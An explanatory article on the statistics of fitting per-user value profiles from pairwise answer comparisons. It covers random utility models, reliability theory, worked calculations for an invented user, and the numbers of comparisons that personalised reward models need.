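# How reliable are individual value profiles inferred from a few dozen comparisons?

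## What a value profile is and what makes one reliable

Some AI systems learn what a person values by asking them to choose between answers. A chatbot might show its user two answers to the same question, one short and blunt, the other longer and warmer with several warnings, and the user clicks on the better one. Each click is one comparison. After a few dozen comparisons, the system fits a value profile, an estimate of how much this person cares about considerations such as brevity, warmth and caution. The profile is usually a list of numbers called weights, one per consideration, though some systems write a description in words instead. The system can then score new answers against the profile and show the user the highest-scoring ones. Engineers call a program that scores answers a reward model, and a personalised reward model if it predicts what a particular user would like.

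*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows the procedure on a small scale. The researchers recruited 87 people online, took questions from their ChatGPT histories, and had them judge pairs of answers, one written with access to stored facts about the user and one without. An AI evaluator scored each pair on twelve features, including the relevance of the remembered facts and the presence of unwarranted personal assumptions. The researchers then fitted one weight per feature, shared across all participants, so that the weighted scores predicted people's choices. A value profile requires fitting the weights separately for each person, from that person's few comparisons.

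Fitting a separate profile to each person preserves differences that a shared model would average out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A single model trained on both users' choices scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user. Pluralistic alignment is the broader aim of making AI systems reflect the differing values of many people instead of one average; Mahbub et al. (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, count representing a whole population's preferences as part of it. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a list of weights fitted to one annotator's comparisons represents that annotator as a potential member of a jury. These uses make sense only if profiles are fairly stable.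 If the same user would have produced a noticeably different list two days later, a system that follows the first list is following chance variation, and part of the disagreement on the jury comes from inconsistency within each member. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field has taken this stability for granted and should find out whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising anything to them.

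### From choices to weights

The basic model is almost a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that one observer, shown the same pair of things on successive occasions, does not always judge them the same way. His things were lifted weights, shades of gray and specimens of handwriting, and he also applied the method to opinions on disputed public issues. He supposed that the impression an item makes on the observer fluctuates around a most common value, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version all items fluctuate independently and by the same amount σ, and then

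P(A over B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / (σ√2))

where S_A and S_B are the two typical impressions and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The √2 is there because two fluctuations enter into each judgment.

Economists call this a random utility model. Each option has a fixed value to the person plus a random part, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests* (Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet, 2016) applies the model to a Swiss survey on water pollution, where the fixed value of each policy is a weighted sum of its attributes.

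Thurstone also noted that a judge who feels generous sees more merit in both handwriting specimens, so the comparison between them comes out much the same. Comparisons therefore cancel any mood that raises both options equally, which ratings from 0 to 100 would not do, but they don't cancel a mood that changes what the person is looking for. A user in a hurry may give brevity twice its usual weight throughout a sitting, which would bias every comparison in that sitting in the same direction. This variation in a person's weights from one sitting to another is called session variance.

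R. Duncan Luce arrived at nearly the same curve in 1959 from an axiom about menus. As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, state it, the chance of choosing an option from a large menu equals the chance of choosing it from a smaller menu that contains it, multiplied by the chance that the choice from the large menu falls somewhere in the smaller one. If the axiom holds on all menus and no option has zero chance, each option a has a positive number v(a), and the person chooses it with probability v(a) divided by the sum of the v's on the menu. Writing u for the logarithm of v turns this into the logit model of economics. (Daniel McFadden, who made that model practical for empirical work, credited Thurstone, Marschak and Luce when he recalled its origins in Access Magazine.) With only two options on the menu it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the usual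 choice in reward modelling:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

To get a profile, one more assumption is necessary, namely that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K

The x's are the option's scores on K features and the w's are the person's weights. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.8 on brevity and 0.3 on warmth, and answer A is one unit briefer than B but two units colder. The difference in value is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which gives A a 55% chance of being chosen. If A were one unit briefer and two units warmer, the difference would be 1.4 and the chance about 80%. The weights are estimated by logistic regression, which finds the ones that make the user's actual choices most probable. Many versions add a penalty on large weights so that a handful of choices cannot produce an extreme profile.

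A value profile depends more on the assumption of a weighted sum than it seems to. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that Luce's axiom can't be tested on choices between two options alone, because there is no smaller menu to test it on. A rule about triangles, in which three options are compared in pairs, can be tested. If a person picks A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, then the odds for A over C must be 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. But comparisons of chatbot answers rarely form triangles, since each pair answers a different question and most pairs appear once. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that when no chain of menus connects two options, we cannot tell from choices how their values compare, and that for some sets of menus, any pattern of choices fits Luce's model. Thirty unrelated pairs are such a set, and only the assumption that the same weights apply to every pair connects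 them. A user who wants brevity in weather reports and detail in medical advice breaks this assumption, and the single brevity weight in that user's profile will depend on which questions happened to come up.

### A noisy chooser and an indifferent one look alike

Choices reveal weights only relative to the person's noise. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, write the model with an extra number α, the scale, which is large when the random part of the person's choices is small. For two options:

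P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(u_A − u_B)))

Doubling α and halving all the weights leaves every probability unchanged, so the data determine only the product of α and the weights. Most software sets α to 1 by convention, so the weights it reports equal that product.

Suppose one user cares a great deal about frankness but answers distractedly, while another reads every word but barely cares about frankness. If each picks the franker answer 55% of the time, the fit gives both the same small weight on frankness, though a system that respected their values should treat them quite differently. Noise shrinks all of a person's weights by the same factor, so a user who cares twice as much about caution as about warmth keeps that 2 to 1 ratio however distractedly they answer, and one could recover it with enough comparisons. With few comparisons, both estimated weights are small and uncertain, so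 their ratio can come out as almost anything.

The same ambiguity arises when an analyst fits the same people's weights at two dates. Brouwer and colleagues note that if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the weights are equal, the analyst cannot tell whether preferences, noise or both changed. Fixing the total size of the weights does not help either. The fitting method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* requires each annotator's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so it cannot represent an erratic annotator's nearly even choices with uniformly smaller weights. It has to shift weight between considerations instead, which may make noise look like a moderate, balanced set of values.

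Decision times can partly solve this problem. People tend to choose faster when they value the two options very differently, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this to learn the strength of preferences as well as their direction. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a barrier, whose height reflects how cautious the person is. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Decision times are only an indirect measure of preference strength, since interruptions can also lengthen them.

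### True scores, error and reliability

Psychologists have a general theory of how far to trust a measurement of a person, which Charles Spearman began in 1904. Revelle and Condon, in *Reliability from α to ω*, set it out in modern notation. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. "True" has a modest meaning here: T is the average that the person would get over many repetitions of the measurement, whether or not the measurement captures what its makers had in mind. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up, and

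reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Reliability ranges from 0, where all the differences between people's scores are error, to 1, where none are. In a value profile, the score X is the estimated weight on one consideration, so each weight has its own reliability.

The standard error of measurement expresses the error in the units of the score. It equals the standard deviation of the observed scores times √(1 − reliability). Reliability measures how well the scores distinguish people from one another, so it falls when people differ less, even if the standard error stays the same. Suppose a questionnaire estimates everyone's weight on honesty with a standard error of 0.3. In a population whose true weights have a standard deviation of 0.9, the reliability is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09) = 0.90. In a more uniform population with a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09)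 = 0.50.

Reliability also indicates how much to trust an unusual score. The best guess at a person's true distance from the average is the observed distance multiplied by the reliability. At a reliability of 0.5, a user whose measured weight on caution is two units above the average is probably only about one unit above it.

More questions mean more reliability, at a rate that Spearman and William Brown worked out independently in 1910. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long, made of equally good questions, has reliability

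r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose ten comparisons measure a weight with reliability 0.40. Forty comparisons (k = 4) would then raise the reliability to 1.6/2.2 = 0.73, and reaching 0.90 would take 135 comparisons (k = 13.5). Each added comparison improves reliability less than the one before. A later calculation gives the number of comparisons a Bradley-Terry profile needs.

The formula assumes that the errors on different questions are independent, so that they average out. Session variance breaks that assumption, and for this reason it matters a good deal which kind of reliability a study reports. One kind is internal consistency: the researcher splits the questions from a single sitting into halves, scores each half, and sees how well the halves agree across people. The best-known index of it is coefficient alpha, and Cronbach (1978), who gave it the name, described it as consistency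 over items with the occasion held fixed. The other kind is retest reliability, the correlation between scores from two different days. Revelle and Condon split the non-error part of a score into a trait, which lasts, and a state, which belongs to the occasion. Both halves of one sitting share the state, so internal consistency counts it as signal. A retest after the mood has passed counts it as noise. In a simplified form, leaving out quirks of the particular questions, the correlation between two well-separated sittings of n comparisons each is

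Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)/n)

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the middle one doesn't. If lasting differences between people have four times the variance of temporary ones, the retest correlation can't exceed 0.80, even with a thousand questions per sitting, while internal consistency approaches 1. A developer who has questioned each user in only one sitting will see internal consistency rise but can't detect the limit on the retest correlation.

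Researchers customarily look for a reliability of about 0.7 in research on groups and 0.9 for decisions about individuals. Both thresholds go back to Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook on psychological measurement. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, found 90 citations of the book in eleven journals of organisational research from 2000 to 2004, 40 of them for the 0.7 rule. But Nunnally offered 0.7 as a way to save time in the early stages of research, and he recommended 0.8 for basic research. Where important decisions depend on one person's score, he called 0.9 the minimum to tolerate and 0.95 the desirable standard, because even at 0.9 the standard error is almost a third of the standard deviation between people.

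These are rules of thumb, and *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls the advice to judge individual measurement by a cutoff of 0.8 or 0.9 misguided, because the standard error measures the precision of a score directly. By either approach, a reliability of 0.7 is too low for measuring one person. The standard error is then 0.55 standard deviations, and a 95% interval extends slightly more than one standard deviation either way. A user who scores exactly average on caution could be anywhere from roughly the 14th to the 86th percentile. Personalisation relies on individual scores, so the stricter standard applies. Averages over a large group tolerate far more error. Error is a bigger problem for a system that tries to represent the spread of values in a group than for one that needs only the average, because error adds to the spread. At a reliability of 0.7, the measured variance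 between people is 1.43 times the real variance.

### Retest agreement, modal share and the limit on prediction

Estimating reliability requires scores from many people. Studies of repeated choices often report one of two simpler measures, which are easy to confuse. Retest agreement is the share of comparisons that a person answers the same way when they see them again. Modal share, called response stability in studies of kidney allocation, is the share of repetitions of a comparison on which a person gives their more frequent answer. Observing modal share directly takes many repetitions.

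A formula connects them. Let a person give their usual answer to some pair with probability p, independently each time. Two answers agree if both are the usual one, which has probability p², or both the unusual one, with probability (1 − p)². So

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The last column of the table gives the difference in value that produces each p in the Bradley-Terry model.

| Modal share p | Retest agreement | Difference in value |
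|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 2.94 |

Agreement is lower than stability because either of the two answers can differ from the person's usual one. The two measures are equal only at the ends of the scale, 0.5 and 1. A reader who sees "68% agreement" in one study and "80% stability" in another could easily conclude that the second group was steadier, when both figures may describe the same behaviour.

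The 68% figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten participants returned after three days and, with their earlier choices hidden, preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons. If all the pairs were equally hard, p was 0.80. This estimate is imprecise. With 75 comparisons, a rough 95% interval for the agreement runs from 57% to 79%, which puts p between 0.69 and 0.88. Participants could also answer "about the same", which the formula leaves out.

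Pairs are never equally hard, however, so a given agreement rate implies a lower average modal share than it would if they were. Suppose a person always gives the same answer on 36% of the pairs and flips a coin on the other 64%. Agreement is again 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68, but the average modal share is now also 0.68, compared with 0.80 when all pairs are equally hard. Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs with 68% agreement falls between these two cases, so its average modal share is between 0.68 and 0.80.

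Modal shares from few repetitions are also biased upwards, because one answer will usually be more frequent even if a person chooses at random. Ten coin flips give an average modal share of 0.62, and two flips give 0.75. Memory inflates both measures too, since a user who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it raises the agreement without having a firmer preference. Revelle and Condon cite evidence that people who answer identical questions twice in one session take only about 80% as long the second time.

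The modal share also limits how accurately anything can predict a person's single answers. Even a predictor given the exact p for every pair can do no better than name the usual answer each time, which is right with probability p. Its average accuracy therefore equals the average modal share, and its remaining errors come from the person's inconsistency. A profile can still predict better than the person's own earlier answers, because it pools many answers and any one of them may have been a slip. If p is 0.80 for every pair, an earlier answer matches a later answer to the same pair 68% of the time, while a good enough profile could reach 80%.

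The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of choices in a test restricted to pairs where the user had called one answer "much better". Retest agreement on such pairs was 73.9%, based on 46 comparisons, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 74% and 85%. The model therefore achieved at least two thirds of the possible improvement over chance, and perhaps nearly all of it. However, the between-day ceiling assumes that the predictor has no information about the random influences on a user's answers that day. A profile fitted and tested on answers from one sitting can also pick up the user's mood that day, so it may score higher than it would a week later.

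### Why a person's answer changes

Under the random utility model, when a user picks A on Tuesday and B on Thursday, the change is due to chance. This explanation is often right. If the user values the two answers almost equally, a minor factor decides the choice, and a different one may decide it next time. Such changes should be more common when the two answers are close in value. Participants who returned after three days repeated 58.6% of the choices they had first marked "slightly better" and 73.9% of those they had marked "much better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with only 29 and 46 comparisons, it could be due to chance. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this explanation in many cases. In their view, someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defend training on it. Collecting more comparisons averages out this noise because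 the errors go in both directions.

Inattention changes answers on easy pairs as well as hard ones. A user who clicks blindly on one pair in ten will never have a modal share above 95%, however far apart the two answers are. The ordinary Bradley-Terry curve has no such limit, so a blind click on an obvious pair pulls all the weights towards zero. To screen for inattention, the memory study discarded 151 of its 972 first-time judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. Screening probably does not catch everything. Researchers disagree about whether inattention explains most inconsistency in AI training data, and Ghafouri and colleagues counter that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass the checks.

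A user may also have changed their mind, perhaps because they read something or regretted following the chatbot's cautious advice. Tuesday's profile was then accurate on Tuesday but is now out of date, and averaging the two days gives a profile that fits the user on neither. A third sitting helps distinguish a real change from chance, which two sittings cannot do. After a real change, the third answer tends to match the second, while under chance it matches the first just as often. Revelle and Condon make a similar point about test scores, where it takes at least three occasions to separate lasting differences from temporary ones.

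A person may have had no preference before the question was asked. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues correlated so weakly that many of them seemed to have no opinion to report. They answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues claim to find them in widely used AI datasets too. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem, which is that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. This would explain why they choose differently when a treatment has "90% survival" than when it has "10% mortality", and why they may choose A over B directly and then give B the higher rating. Unlike a non-attitude,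 which carries no information, a constructed preference shows which considerations can influence the person. Random utility models fit weights to both without distinguishing them.

Constructed preferences can also make a retest look better than it should. If the wording, order and layout are the same on both days, they bias the user's answers in the same direction each time, and part of the agreement comes from that shared bias. To detect this, researchers have to reword the question or swap the order of the answers between sittings. A user who always takes "more helpful" to mean "more informative", when the developer meant "more supportive", will still pass every consistency test, and their profile will contain a highly reliable weight on the wrong value. For such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the question, along with statistical tests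 of whether the same item works differently in different groups.

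## A calculation of how many comparisons one person must make

Ana is an invented chatbot user whose choices between answers depend on eight qualities. Her true weights are 0.8 on brevity, −0.7 on caution, 0.6 on warmth, 0.5 on frankness, −0.4 on formality, 0.3 on humour, 0.1 on worked examples and 0 on cited sources. A negative weight means she prefers answers with less of that quality. Because we know Ana's true weights, as we never could with a real person, we can calculate how close a fitted profile would come to them.

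The features are standardised, so the difference between two randomly paired answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each feature. Differences on separate features are independent. Across all users, the true weights on each consideration have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, or a variance of 0.25. Ana's eight weights are typical in size, since their squares add up to 2, an average of 0.25 each.

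### What one comparison reveals

Suppose answer A is one unit briefer, one unit warmer and one unit more cautious than answer B, and the same otherwise. The difference in value is 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.7, so the Bradley-Terry model gives Ana a 67% chance of choosing A. To see how much her choice reveals about her weight on brevity, consider the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of her choices, which logistic regression maximises. For one comparison, its slope with respect to one weight is (y − p)x, where y is 1 if she chooses A and 0 if she chooses B, p is her chance of choosing A, and x is the difference between the answers on that feature. At the true weights the slope is zero on average, because y averages p. The variance of the slope is

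I = p(1 − p)x²

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. It also equals the curvature of the log-likelihood, so it measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weight moves away from its best value. For this pair it is 0.67 × 0.33 × 1² = 0.22.

If A were one unit less cautious than B, all three differences would favour A. The difference in value would be 2.1, and Ana would choose A 89% of the time. The information about brevity would be only 0.10, because her choice would be easy to predict.

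Over many random pairs, the differences in value have a variance of 2, the sum of Ana's squared weights. Averaging p(1 − p) over a normal distribution with that variance gives 0.182, and x² averages 1, so each comparison carries about 0.18 units of information about each weight. (The exact figure is nearer 0.17, because pairs that differ a lot on a feature Ana cares about also tend to be more predictable.)

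Ana is about as consistent as real users seem to be. Her retest agreement, the chance that she makes the same choice twice, is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) averages 0.18, she would repeat 64% of her choices, compared with 68% for users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

### From one comparison to two hundred

Information from independent comparisons adds up, and the squared standard error of a weight is approximately the inverse of the total:

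SE² ≈ 1/(0.18n)

With a variance of 0.25 between people, this gives

reliability ≈ 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/(0.18n)) ≈ n / (n + 22)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula again, with a reliability of 1/23 for a single comparison. With 30 comparisons, the total information is 0.182 × 30 = 5.46, the squared standard error is 1/5.46 = 0.183, and the reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.183) = 0.58.

| Comparisons | Standard error of a weight | Reliability | Chance of misranking two weights that differ by 0.3 |
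|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 31% |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 300 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 6% |

The last column applies to pairs of weights that are 0.3 apart, such as Ana's 0.8 on brevity and 0.5 on frankness. The error in the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of √2 times the standard error, so the chance of wrongly putting frankness first is Φ(−0.3/(√2 × SE)). In this population, about a third of the pairs of weights within a person are less than 0.3 apart, or about nine of the 28 pairs in a profile of eight weights.

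After 30 comparisons, the 95% interval for Ana's weight on brevity runs from about 0 to 1.6, although brevity is what she cares about most. There is a 24% chance that her estimated weight on humour is negative, in which case the system would steer her away from jokes she likes. It takes about 200 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.9, the customary minimum for decisions about individuals.

These numbers depend on how much people's weights differ. If the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.64 instead of 0.5, agreement in Ana's population would be 68%, as in the memory study. Reliability would then be 0.66 at 30 comparisons and reach 0.90 at about 136.

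### Where the table is too optimistic

The formula for the standard error holds exactly only when comparisons greatly outnumber unknowns. With few comparisons, some set of weights may predict all of Ana's choices. Making those weights larger then always improves the fit, so logistic regression has no finite estimate. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) proves that in large problems with normally distributed features, this failure sets in abruptly at a certain ratio of unknowns to observations. For choices as predictable as Ana's, the boundary is about 0.40 unknowns per comparison, or 20 comparisons for eight weights. In a problem as small as hers, the transition is gradual, so the fit would still fail for some users with 30 comparisons.

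Even when an estimate exists, it can be considerably less accurate than the formula implies. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) reports a simulation with 4,000 observations and 800 unknowns, or five observations per unknown, the ratio Ana would reach at 40 comparisons. The estimated weights were about 1.5 times too large, and their standard error was 4.75, where the usual formula gives 2.66. Inflating every weight by the same factor does not affect reliability, but it does make predictions overconfident, so a choice that Ana would make 80% of the time would look 89% certain. Dividing the weights by 1.5 reduces the standard error to 3.17, which still makes the error variance 42% larger than the formula gives. The same increase would reduce Ana's reliability at 40 comparisons from 0.65 to 0.56. Her own increase is probably somewhat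 smaller, because the simulated choices were more predictable than hers. With ten observations per unknown, the paper's results imply an increase of only 16%.

*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) reports similar problems in simulations based on a real survey. Employees of the University of California, Davis, had chosen between hypothetical flights that differed in price, emissions, departure airport and whether they were non-stop. The model had 24 unknowns because it let the weights on these four features depend on facts about the traveller, such as age. With 24 to 48 comparisons, almost none of the 3,000 simulated runs produced a finite estimate. Nearly all did by about 192 comparisons, but the typical error was still well above the theoretical minimum and approached it only beyond about 250. A standard remedy, the Firth correction, adds a term to the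 likelihood that keeps the estimates finite. Li and Xu found it much steadier and recommend it as the default for such problems.

The calculation also assumes that the features are independent, which lowers the estimate. Short answers usually contain fewer warnings, so we can't tell from the choices whether a user who picks them likes brevity or dislikes caution. If the other seven features account for half the variance of a feature, the squared standard error of its weight roughly doubles. The 22 in the formula then becomes 44, and reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes about 400 comparisons.

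Tastes that everyone shares also increase the number of comparisons needed. The table assumes that the average user is neutral about every consideration, but most people probably prefer a clear answer to a muddled one. If the eight population averages were spread out with a standard deviation of 0.5, choices would be more predictable, each would carry about 0.15 units of information, and reaching 0.90 would take about 240 comparisons. A longer list of considerations has the same effect and also leaves fewer comparisons per unknown. With 20 considerations, 30 comparisons would rarely give a finite estimate, which is one reason some methods describe each user by a few dimensions shared with other users.

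A better method of fitting the model would not remove the basic limit. By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimate can have a smaller variance than the inverse of the Fisher information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that maximum likelihood, the method used in ordinary logistic regression, achieves the best possible error rate for the Bradley-Terry model, up to constant factors.

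Those constants make most theoretical results useless for planning a questionnaire. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) shows that the squared error grows with the number of unknowns and shrinks with the number of comparisons. For a simplified model in which the person reports a noisy numerical difference, the proven limits on the best achievable error are 0.00013 and 0.68 times the same ratio. The number of comparisons needed could therefore differ by a factor of more than 5,000. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, study N items with d features each and prove that a number of comparisons of the order of

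d × N × log³N / ε²

is enough to estimate the weights to within an error ε, up to a common multiplier. Halving the error on a given set of items thus takes four times as many comparisons, as it does in Ana's table. Their guarantee covers comparisons that reuse the same items and so are not independent, and unlike Ana's formula it also grows with the number of items. Li and Xu prove that a finite estimate is very likely once the comparisons exceed a multiple of the number of unknowns to the power 3/2, apart from logarithmic factors. Their condition for full accuracy can grow as fast as the square. For eight unknowns these powers are about 23 and 64, but the theorems leave open what to multiply them by.

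### Several short sittings or one long one

So far Ana's weights have been the same every day. Now let each weight vary from one sitting to another with a variance of 0.05, a fifth of the variance between people. The standard deviation is then 0.22, so on about two days in three her weight on brevity would be between 0.58 and 1.02. If she answers n comparisons in total, spread evenly over m sittings, then

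reliability = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05/m + 1/(0.18n))

With one sitting, the reliability can't exceed 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, however many questions she answers. Two hundred comparisons in one sitting give a reliability of 0.76, compared with 0.90 in the table. Sixty comparisons give 0.64 in one sitting but 0.70 when split into three sittings of 20 on different days, because the split averages out some of the variation between days.

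To reach 0.90 in two sittings, Ana would have to answer about 990 comparisons in each. She would need 165 per sitting with three sittings, 62 with five, and 24 with ten. Spreading the questions over more sittings therefore greatly reduces the total number of comparisons, and a chatbot that occasionally asks its user to compare two answers spreads them out automatically. The 0.05 figure is an assumption.

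Weights can also change within a sitting. Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask In Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, reanalysed 21 commercial surveys in which people chose between products described by a few attributes. In the 18 surveys where they could compare brand and price, the importance of brand relative to price fell by about 20% from the first half of the questions to the second. In the larger surveys, brand mattered almost twice as much as price on the first question and about as much as price on the tenth. The shift was smaller when respondents had already done a related exercise. Johnson and Orme do not know whether the early or the late answers are more accurate, and suggest that it depends on whether the real purchase is an impulse or a considered decision. A profile of Ana based on her first ten comparisons might also differ systematically from one based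 on her next ten, and the calculation above does not account for this.

### How many choices surveys ask people to make

Survey researchers rarely ask one person to make close to 200 choices. Johnson and Orme reanalysed surveys with 8 to 20 choices each and concluded that people can usually answer at least 20 without loss of quality, since answers in the second half were slightly more reliable than those in the first. Respondents also sped up, from about 35 seconds for the first choice to about 12 for the last. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* tested up to 30 choices per person and found only a limited increase in careless answering. In the preparatory work for *Assessing preferences for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) delivery services via online pharmacies*, most participants thought they could answer only 7 to 10 before tiring, and the researchers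 settled on eight.

Product descriptions are quick to read, but two chatbot answers may be several paragraphs long. At a minute per pair, 200 comparisons would take Ana more than three hours.

Surveys can manage with so few choices per person because they mostly estimate group averages. A common rule of thumb, due to Johnson and Orme, sets the minimum number of respondents at

N ≥ 500c / (t × a)

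where c is the largest number of levels that any attribute has, t is the number of choices per respondent and a is the number of options in each choice. In effect, every level has to appear at least 500 times across the whole survey. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* used three levels and six choices between two treatments, so the rule gave 500 × 3/(6 × 2) = 125 respondents. Nobody intended the rule for a survey of one person, but with N = 1 it gives 750 choices. It is also fairly crude. *Medical Brain Drain*, a survey of 527 medical students who made 16 choices each, used it as a benchmark while noting that there is no generally accepted formula for models in which tastes vary between people.

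Johnson and Orme also found that doubling the number of choices per person reduced the error in the group averages by about 30%. They considered this roughly as good as doubling the number of respondents, which seems too favourable. Their measure of error, one minus a squared correlation, behaves like a variance, so it should fall by nearly half in the larger surveys if the extra answers were as good as answers from new people. Asking each person more questions cannot correct for an unusual sample. This doesn't matter for a profile of Ana alone, but Johnson and Orme were still pessimistic about individual profiles because choice surveys seldom collect enough information to estimate them.

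### Choosing more informative pairs

Choosing pairs deliberately rather than at random can reduce the number of comparisons needed. The information from a comparison, p(1 − p)x², is highest when the two options differ a lot on the features but their advantages cancel, so the outcome is still uncertain. In the first example, A was briefer and warmer than B but one unit more cautious. If A were two units more cautious, the difference in value would be 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.4 = 0. The person would be equally likely to choose either option, and the comparison's information would rise from 0.22 to 0.25 on brevity and from 0.22 to 1.0 on caution.

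With several weights, the information is a matrix, and the diagonal of its inverse gives the squared standard errors. A D-optimal design chooses the pairs that maximise the determinant of this matrix, which minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for the weights. An A-optimal design minimises the sum of the squared standard errors. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies these old criteria to chatbot reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that choose the annotators as well as the comparisons. Choosing annotators helps when fitting a shared reward model, but not when profiling one user.

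Using evenly balanced pairs would moderately reduce the number of comparisons. If every pair were an even choice for Ana and the feature differences stayed as large as before, the average information would rise from 0.18 to 0.25. A reliability of 0.90 would then take 144 comparisons instead of about 200, or 27% fewer. In *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, Huber and Zwerina (1996) reduced the number of respondents needed by 10 to 50% across five survey designs. Balancing a pair requires some prior estimate of the weights, but they still found substantial reductions when the initial guesses were badly wrong. A system that updates its estimates after each answer must rely on its own early estimates to choose pairs, so a few careless answers at the start can affect which pairs Ana sees later.

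However, people answer the most informative pairs least consistently. On a perfectly balanced pair, Ana's retest agreement is 50%, the same as for someone with no preferences. A developer who retested her on these pairs could easily conclude that her profile was worthless.

The calculation also assumes that Ana's choices are no noisier when the trade-offs are harder. Information about the weights grows with the square of the scale, which is larger when choices are less noisy. If hard trade-offs reduced her scale by 15%, the entire gain from balancing would disappear. Small influences, such as the order of the answers, also matter most when the options are otherwise evenly matched. Exactly balanced pairs reveal the ratios between her weights but not their overall size, because she would be equally likely to choose either option whether she cared a lot or very little. A sensible questionnaire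 would therefore include some lopsided pairs, which would also help detect people who click without reading.

### Borrowing information from other users

Hierarchical estimation reduces the error without asking Ana anything more. It first estimates how weights are distributed in the whole population, using everyone's choices, and then works out where in that distribution each person probably lies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given Ana's choices is proportional to the probability of her choices given those weights, times how common the weights are in the population. In the present example, the resulting estimate is approximately

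population average + reliability × (Ana's own estimate − population average)

This is the correction for unusual scores from classical test theory. With 30 comparisons, Ana's true weight of 0.8 on brevity would appear on average as 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.46. With 200, it would appear as 0.72. Across all users, the correction reduces the typical error at 30 comparisons from 0.43 to 0.33.

In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, Revelt and Train (1999) tested the method on simulated customers who each chose repeatedly among three options. Two of the four weights varied between customers, with a standard deviation of 1. Estimates based only on the population distribution were off by 0.8 on average. The average error fell to about 0.72 after one choice per customer, 0.45 after ten, 0.35 after twenty and 0.25 after fifty. After ten choices the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.82,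 which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.67. That is higher than Ana's after 30, but their problem was easier because only two weights were unknown, these varied twice as much as hers, and the method was given the true population distribution.

The method also improved predictions about real people. Revelt and Train used a survey in which households made 8 to 12 choices among electricity suppliers, and they held back each household's last choice as a test. Predictions that used the household's own earlier choices were far more accurate than predictions from the population distribution alone. But each household made all its choices in one sitting, so this test could not show whether the estimated tastes would hold on another day.

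Pulling estimates towards the average improves them on average across users, but may make them worse for people with unusual values. In Ana's population, with 30 comparisons, it worsens the estimate for anyone whose true weight is more than about 1.65 standard deviations from the average. About one person in ten has such a weight on any one consideration, but with eight considerations more than half of all users have at least one. If a user's most distinctive value is an intense preference for frankness, their profile would predict most of their choices well but show only a moderate preference for frankness.

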